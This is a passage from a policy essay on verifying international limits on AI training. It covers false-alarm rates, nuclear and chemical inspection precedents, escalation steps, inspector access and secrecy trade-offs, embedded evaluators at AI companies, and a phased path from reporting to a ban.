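Fewer than one alarm in a hundred points to a real violation. An honest operator with one site has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a country with 100 sites should expect twelve a year. If inspectors treated every alarm as a proven breach, they would soon accuse nearly every country with a large AI industry, and operators and governments would learn to ignore the accusations.

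A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it doesn't share the first test's weaknesses. Applied to the same alarms, another test with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would leave about 1.2 false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so about 40% of the remaining alarms would be true. A third such test would raise that share to 98%. But each test also misses some violations, so the chance of catching the cheating site falls from 90% with one test to 81% with two and 73% with three.

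Testing fewer sites also reduces false alarms. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could skip small sites. If that left 100 sites to test, they would get about 12 false alarms a year, and 7% of all alarms would be true. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require testing many more sites, which would produce many more false alarms.

### What an alarm means under each rule

Under a total ban, an alarm about frontier training outside the joint laboratory amounts to an accusation. No explanation can make such a run lawful, so the operator has to show that it did not happen or stayed below the threshold. A government may refuse to open the site for fear of exposing secrets, and its rivals may take the refusal as an admission of guilt. False alarms are therefore harmful under a ban, and they are also more common if inspectors raise alarms on weak evidence because they fear missing even one run.

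Under a cap on run size, many alarms would be disputes about measurement. The measurement error at a single site may be so large that inspectors still can't tell whether a run exceeded the cap, even after re-running part of the work.

A suspected violation is easiest to resolve under a reporting rule. If inspectors notice an undeclared run, the company may have misread the rules or misstated the run's size, and a corrected declaration may settle the matter without anyone stopping training. The correction gives the other states the information about the run that they wanted from the agreement.

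This leniency can undermine the rule. If a company can correct its declaration after an alarm without penalty, L is zero, and the deterrence condition requires a detection rate of 100%. The company then loses nothing by keeping every run secret and declaring only those that inspectors find. An agreement could let companies correct honest mistakes without penalty before inspectors ask, and impose a modest penalty for later corrections, increasing it with each repetition.

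### The targets that nuclear inspectors use

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit targets for decades. The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them, and it sets its goals in terms of quantity, time and probability.

Material is measured in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time limits depend on how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The table combines these values with the detection deadlines in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. Those deadlines apply unless the agency has already concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

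| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from most other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

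These deadlines are a compromise. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish making components before the next inspection a month later.

For the accounting of declared material, the 2001 glossary gives detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and the 2022 edition adds a "medium" level of 50%. Inspectors choose the acceptable rate of false alarms before they run a test. The older edition puts it at 5% or less, and the newer one gives 1% as an example. The IAEA then calculates how many items to check:

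n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a violator would have to falsify to obtain the goal amount.

An AI agreement could set its goals in the same way. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the counterpart of a significant quantity might be a quarter of that, or about 58,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days. If that many chips were missing from a declared stock of 20 million, inspectors would need to check about 77 randomly chosen chips for a 20% chance of finding at least one missing, 240 for a 50% chance and 794 for a 90% chance. Raising the chance from 20% to 90% takes about ten times as many checks, though 794 chips is still a small number for an international agency.

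The deadline would depend on the cluster's size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents takes about 58 days to perform a quarter of a 10^27 FLOP run, so a monthly check would usually leave time to act. The 700,000 at New Carlisle take about eight days, so inspectors there would need to check at least weekly.

The 90% nuclear detection target applies only to the accounting of declared material. The glossary gives no number for the chance of finding a secret enrichment plant. In the 1990s the agency began looking much harder for undeclared activities after discovering some in states it was already inspecting. An AI agreement that promised 90% detection based on declared chips would likewise not cover undeclared ones.

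### Three inspections or seven

Governments have also argued about error rates without agreeing on the statistics. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Distant instruments could record the shock from an underground test but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites each year.

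The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year and regarded any more as spying. He believed he was accepting an American offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections in conversations held without an interpreter. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten. On 1 April 1963 the Americans and British formally proposed seven, according to the official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA).

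American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, partly because they expected different numbers of suspicious events. ACDA's director, William Foster, expected 40 or 50 a year, thought intelligence might rule out as many as half, and considered six inspections acceptable, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, in the *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), estimated about 60 events and thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected about 150 events. In a February 1963 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, they defended a minimum of 12 to 20 inspections, based on a rule of inspecting 20% of suspicious events.

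The table shows what three and seven inspections would have achieved under each estimate. The figure of 25 events is Foster's estimate after intelligence had ruled out half. The table assumes that inspectors choose events at random and recognise every test they visit. Six tests is the fewest that Foster was told, or believed, it would take to develop a limited fusion weapon.

| Suspicious events a year | One secret test: 3 inspections | One secret test: 7 inspections | Six secret tests: 3 inspections | Six secret tests: 7 inspections |
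|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 28% | 58% | 90% |
| 60 | 5% | 12% | 28% | 54% |
| 150 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 25% |

The number of events mattered as much as the number of inspections. Three inspections among 25 events give a slightly better chance of catching a series than seven among 60. This helps explain how ACDA could claim a good probability of detecting a series while the Joint Chiefs cited calculations that showed a very low one. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Colonel Smith complained that the proposed system looked statistically unsound once everyone started discussing probabilities.

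Intelligence could improve on random selection, but the Joint Chiefs warned against dismissing events because of where they occurred. If the Americans stopped suspecting events in the Arctic because testing there was difficult, the Soviet Union would have a reason to test there. The Joint Chiefs also calculated that the search areas ACDA proposed were so small that more than half of the inspections at real test sites would miss the test.

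Statistics could not settle how much of this risk to accept. Foster's staff thought that one test, or a few, might escape detection but that inspectors would detect a meaningful series. That was a judgement about the military value of a few tests, or about G. With 60 events, a 90% chance of catching a series of six would have taken 19 inspections. Every inspection of an earthquake would have exposed Soviet territory to foreign observers for no result.

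An earlier American background paper, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, rejected any inspection quota based on a "purely political decision" and demanded one derived from scientific facts. But by 1963 domestic politics also constrained the number. Goodby, who worked on the negotiations at ACDA, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that President Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept two or three inspections after the United States had recently asked for twenty. Goodby adds that the Western side tried to offer fewer inspections in return for better ones, but the Soviet delegation would discuss only the number. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept.

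In 1962 Finkelstein asked whether having no agreement would be worse than having an imperfect system. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the treaty signed in August left underground tests lawful. The two governments did not agree to limit those tests until the threshold treaty of 1974. A similar deadlock over AI would leave frontier training unrestricted while negotiators argued about whether verification must detect 50% or 90% of violations.

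### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Inspectors can investigate an alarm before deciding whether to declare a breach. The IAEA first treats a mismatch between records, or between records and what inspectors see, as a "discrepancy", which the operator may be able to explain. A discrepancy of one significant quantity or more counts as a possible "anomaly", which inspectors must resolve to meet their goals. Refusing access and tampering with the agency's equipment are also anomalies, so an operator can't avoid scrutiny by obstructing the inspection.

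An AI agreement could set out five steps in advance:

1. Clarification: inspectors ask the operator to explain the finding within a few days and to supply the relevant records. Most false alarms should end here, as should honest mistakes under a reporting rule.
2. Focused investigation: inspectors use a different method to examine the disputed chips or jobs, for example by counting the chips or re-running part of the work.
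3. Wider access: if the doubt remains, inspectors look at connected sites and question the people involved.
4. Temporary shutdown: the operator stops the disputed work while the investigation continues.
5. Partial penalty: if inspectors still can't establish what happened, the state loses something that others can restore later, such as some of its new chip deliveries.

The order of these steps should depend on how quickly the cluster could finish a forbidden run. Suppose a run takes 100 days, a monthly test first detects it on day 55, and the first three steps take 35 days. The shutdown then comes on day 90, only 10 days before the run would finish. A cluster that could finish in 33 days would have to be shut down before its operators answered questions. Shutting down an inference site could interrupt a service that millions of people use, so inspectors might instead slow the links between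 groups of chips, if the equipment allowed it.

Temporary shutdowns and partial penalties can deter much more cheating. Suppose inspectors can prove 30% of breaches and have strong but inconclusive evidence of another 40%. If they act only on proof, they deter cheating only when the gain is less than 0.43 times the loss from the full penalty. If they also stop the suspected runs and impose a quarter of the full penalty, they can deter gains of up to 1.33 times that loss, about three times as much.

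Honest operators would sometimes be subject to these measures too. Negotiators could limit the harm by setting a maximum length for shutdowns and compensating operators whom the investigation clears. A partial penalty is easier to justify when the state has obstructed the investigation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, even when nobody has proved that a forbidden run took place.

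States would also need to decide who may order each step. Inspectors could handle clarification and focused investigation themselves, but a shutdown ordered by a competitor would look like sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the verification equipment. This protects against abuse, but under either a monopoly or a cap, a violator's allies among those parties could withhold approval and delay a shutdown until the violator's run had finished.

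## How much access inspectors need, and in what order to introduce it

Inspectors can investigate an alarm only as far as the agreement gives them access. The table lists what they would need to see under each rule. It assumes that every rule targets training runs of about 10^27 FLOP, and that a total ban still allows states to run finished models on large clusters.

| What inspectors need to see | Reporting rule | Ownership cap | Run-size cap | Total ban |
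|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Large clusters and new chips | Every chip that counts towards the cap, with its owner | Large clusters, old and new, with their users | Large clusters, old and new, with their users |
| Declared sites | Occasional visits | Visits to count chips | Permanent access where large runs take place | Visits to confirm that inference sites have not changed |
| Power meters | To reveal undeclared runs | Not needed | To reveal undeclared runs | To reveal training at inference sites |
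| Traffic between chips | A few samples | Not needed | Detailed records of every large run | Confirmation that the links stay slow |
| Code and data | A few samples | Not needed | Samples from every large run, and the weights that connect one run to the next | Samples of declared work |
| Staff | Engineers on declared runs | People who buy, install and scrap chips | Engineers on declared runs | Former frontier researchers, wherever they now work |
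| Undeclared or military premises | On strong evidence of a hidden run | On strong evidence of a hidden cluster | On strong evidence of a hidden cluster | On weaker evidence and at short notice |

Inspectors need to know the least about a laboratory's work when they verify a cap on chip ownership, but they need to see rental contracts if the cap also covers rented chips.

Under a reporting rule, meters and a few samples of the work may be enough, because inspectors need a precise figure only for runs near the reporting threshold.

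Verifying a run-size cap requires the most intrusive inspections inside a laboratory if competing companies train close to the limit. To tell a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP from one of 1.1 × 10^27, inspectors need detailed traffic records, code and data to re-run, and the weights at the start and end of each run. Together these reveal nearly everything about how a company trains its best model. Under a monopoly, inspectors need the same access at the joint laboratory's sites.

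Verifying a total ban requires less knowledge of what others are building than verifying a cap does, because inspectors at an inference site do not need to know how the developer trained the model.

But a ban can need a wider right to search. A hidden cluster of a given size is equally hard to find under a ban and a cap, but missing it may do more damage under a ban. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than allowing it none, because cheating would shift the balance of power more under a total ban. To reach a higher detection rate, inspectors would have to visit more premises, with less notice and less evidence of a violation.

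### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman want to explain why states so rarely limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides money. Their answer is that access which proves compliance often exposes other secrets. They model two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. The monitoring state needs enough access to make secret arming a bad bet. But if it learns too much, it may do better by exploiting the information, for example to plan an attack, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if

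least access that deters cheating ≤ most access that is safe to grant

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on inspectors' access. In the model, the two states could then always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Under the deterrence condition for detection rates, the access a state can safely grant may be enough for a cap but not for a ban. Suppose the most access it can safely grant gives inspectors a 70% chance of catching a breach. If the gain from exceeding a cap equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need a chance above 50%, so the states can agree. If the gain from breaking a ban is nine times the loss, inspectors need a chance above 90%, and the states can't agree unless someone finds a less revealing way to inspect.

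Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

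A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A government whose AI chips were mostly idle or broken might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that sceptics at home are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections they demand would be unsafe. Their case studies support this explanation for particular negotiations, but don't show how often secrecy was the deciding factor.

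Inspection conflicts most with secrecy when the restricted activity takes place in a building that also holds other secrets. A frontier cluster holds a company's weights, data and training methods, and may also be used for intelligence work. Inspections to verify a cap near the frontier would expose all of these. If a joint laboratory had a monopoly on frontier development, the main secrets at other sites would be customers' data and military work.

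### Whether better analysis helps

Better technology has sometimes eased this conflict. American-Soviet talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had meanwhile made it possible to monitor missiles without inspections.

Daley argues that better analysis of inspection data can also make the conflict worse. A series of routine reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and breakdown records may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could learn more by combining these records with satellite images, hiring data and publications. The inspected state must also consider what a future AI system might infer from data inspectors collect now.

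He describes a loop in which a state that fears these inferences restricts its data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand still more. The inspected state then becomes more afraid of spying and restricts access again.

The satellite example does not refute Daley because satellites replaced inspections, and he is concerned with what rivals can extract from data that a state hands over. The loop depends on rivals receiving detailed data, so he wants monitoring channels to separate information about compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it a conjecture that filterability would work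 against a hostile state.

### Tests that answer only yes or no

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its radar and stealth technology. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

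A similar device for AI could report only whether a site had done any training. This would suit a ban well, because the device would give the same answer every week at a site that honestly ran only inference, and the site's rivals would learn nothing new. Under a cap, inspectors need a running total for each run so they can step in before the run crosses the limit, and that total reveals when the laboratory started and how fast its cluster works. Less frequent reports would reveal less, but inspectors might then step in too late, since a site like New Carlisle could do a quarter of a 10^27 FLOP run in about eight days.

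When a device reports a breach, inspectors may need code and data to answer questions that the report leaves open, but the owner will not want to hand over this material. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose examining it in a data centre that both sides have checked, without showing either side the other's secrets. Data centres under inspection would also need purpose-built verification hardware. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

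### Managed access to suspicious sites

Inspectors have to get inside a hidden site before they can test anything there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state may then use "managed access", which allows it to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. States have rehearsed these procedures, but none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so their value against a determined violator is uncertain.

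Managed access suits a search for AI chips because inspectors can recognise and count servers without reading a screen. It is much less useful for finding out what the chips did, because that evidence is on the computers, which a state can log off. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant leaves the chemical evidence in place.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. A state would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. An operator could not remove 230,000 chips in that time but might remove 230, which fill only about 29 eight-chip servers. The operator could also erase software from a site of either size before inspectors entered.

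The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If intelligence has narrowed the search to 40 buildings and one hides a cluster, 20 random visits have a 50% chance of finding it. With 400 candidates, the chance is 5%. Few buildings can supply the 230 megawatts that a hidden 10^27 FLOP run might need, so 20 visits could be enough to enforce a limit of that size. They would be far too few for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because many ordinary buildings have enough power for a run that small.

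A bigger weakness is that the agreement's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. A total ban would need a rule closer to that one.

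Military data centres are even harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated checks there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. If nobody can verify a site's work, its owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Switching them off protects secrets, but a military that needs its computers will resist it. Other states may also find lighter checks unfair, or suspect that the site is an ideal place to hide violations. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran left a similar gap. According to Coe and Vaynman, it included extensive monitoring of civilian nuclear facilities but none of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

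An agreement with a high legal threshold can allow some military secrecy. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a closed site with 10,000 H100-equivalents poses little threat by itself, so inspectors might only have to count its chips. The agreement would also have to limit the total number of chips at closed sites, because ten sites of that size working together could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 230 days. Keeping AI chips away from sensitive premises where possible would also help, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

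### The joint laboratory as inspector

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 proposed to make inspectors more welcome by having them offer useful help. Engineers from the Atomic Development Authority would visit national power reactors often, mainly to give technical advice, and would notice anything suspicious. Its scientists would visit research reactors as both colleagues and inspectors. The report argued that this would work far better than direct inspection, and it proposed large-scale formal inspection only for raw materials. The Authority would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made another material dangerous.

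A joint AI laboratory could work in the same way. Its engineers could help member states run its models on their own clusters, and would see unusual network links or unexplained gaps in the work.

The drawback is that the laboratory gains from some of its own findings. In a coexistence design, an alarm that halts a competitor's run puts the joint laboratory ahead, even if the alarm is false. Under a monopoly, the laboratory has no lawful frontier competitors, but it would still sell AI services and could favour a low threshold that kept smaller developers out of its market. In Forethought's American-led design, the laboratory's staff might also hesitate to accuse an American company.

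The consultants of 1946 suggested a partial remedy. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state for access. This would prevent the Authority from judging its own accusations. A court that took months would be too slow for AI, though, because the largest clusters could finish a training run in about 33 days.

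A separate inspectorate that borrows engineers from the joint laboratory for fixed terms would keep much of the expertise and reduce the conflict of interest. The borrowed engineers should not decide whether a finding is a breach or take a competitor's technical details back to the laboratory. The inspectorate would also have to examine the joint laboratory, which may be the easier part of its work because Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified. International institutions usually give their members enough information to check that nobody is misusing what they share.

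### Surveillance and concentration of power

A successful inspectorate would know where the world's AI chips are, who uses them and where leading researchers work. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to projects with thousands of chips, use tests that protect confidential data, and vet every network tap and sensor. Inspectors can limit themselves to such large projects only if the legal threshold is high, since a limit of 10^24 FLOP requires them to watch much smaller clusters.

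Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse chip tracking, monitoring of training and records of researchers for authoritarian ends. They propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people.

That comparison supports a halt better than it supports a monopoly. A halt bars everyone from building such a system, whereas a monopoly puts the most capable models in one organisation. If that organisation also ran the inspections, it could use what it learned about everyone else's computing to protect its own position.

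Some parts of the MIRI draft concentrate power too. Under it, the United States and China would receive everything the inspectors collect, unfiltered, so a third country that opens its data centres to inspectors also opens them to both governments. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if it can't confirm compliance, so at the start the two governments together could disable other countries' AI services. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about equipment that both monitors and enforces.

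### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies already let outsiders work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Testing a finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise during its development or internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone.

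In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace.

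METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least tell whether they are relying on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

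This arrangement shows that outsiders can work with a company's secrets without publishing them, but it is far from treaty inspection. The companies take part voluntarily and choose their evaluators, who study the risks of models and don't search for undeclared chips. Anthropic also gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons, and inspectors would need this information to check a cap on the size of training runs.

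An American reader may accept METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence, but the Chinese government is unlikely to accept a conclusion about an American laboratory if that laboratory has edited the report. The embedded auditors in the MIRI draft would come from the American and Chinese governments and work in selected high-risk organisations. No current agreement between a company and an evaluator comes close to this arrangement. A treaty would also need to stop the inspected company from having the final say on redactions, for instance by giving the full evidence to a small panel that both sides trust.

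### From reporting to a cap to a ban

Because most of this access doesn't exist yet, states might begin with a rule that needs less of it. Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to their halt, as one possible path and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
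3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The full agreement, including the ban on large training runs, takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. States build it cautiously once they have solutions.

The second stage's notice of training runs is a simple reporting rule. A cap on run size would fit in the third stage, while the two countries test their equipment. The plan's pace depends mainly on political will, but negotiators could also make each step depend on what inspectors have shown they can do.

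Reporting can start with chip registers, satellite images, site visits and protected channels for staff. Before a cap of 10^27 FLOP is added, inspectors should be able to account for all but about 58,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do a quarter of a run that size in 100 days. They should also have estimated the size of several declared runs for which the owner had recorded the true figure in a sealed file. If their estimates are still off by a factor of two, the cap will lead to disputes they can't settle.

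Before a ban begins, inspectors should have found test runs that states deliberately hid among ordinary inference, without raising too many false alarms. They should also have completed challenge inspections at military sites in both countries. Under a monopoly design, the joint laboratory has to be working and open to inspection by then, because states will give up their own frontier models and rely on the laboratory's.

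When states move from a cap to a ban and national laboratories stop frontier training, inspectors no longer need detailed records of how the laboratories train, but they need a stronger right to search. States should therefore practise challenge inspections during the reporting stage, when a finding leads to a corrected declaration rather than a shutdown. A coexistence design could stop at the cap and never need the stronger search right.

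The main objection to a gradual approach is that untracked chips accumulate. If additions to the world's stock keep growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers will add about 80 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If inspectors lose track of 1% of these, the missing chips could complete three training runs of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Scher and colleagues raise the same objection to registering existing clusters in stages, which gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Under their schedule, inspectors visit the largest sites on the first day to stop anyone from moving chips out. Chip tracking therefore has to be thorough from the beginning, even if limits on training come later.

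Laboratories would also keep advancing while the reporting rule and the cap were in force. If one trained a model that could do most AI research by itself, a later ban would have to cover what people used that model for as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find use much harder to check than training.

But an immediate ban could not be verified well either. States would have to rely on chip counts, visits and informants, and switch off large clusters that nobody could check. Governments that thought a catastrophe was close might accept this, while others would probably refuse.

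Waiting for the five years of technical work that Harack and colleagues envisage could make AI development harder to detect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a task that needs 230,000 chips today will need about 950 by then, too few for satellites to find reliably. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. He recommends that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies start testing AI verification now in short cycles, before governments have settled their negotiating positions.
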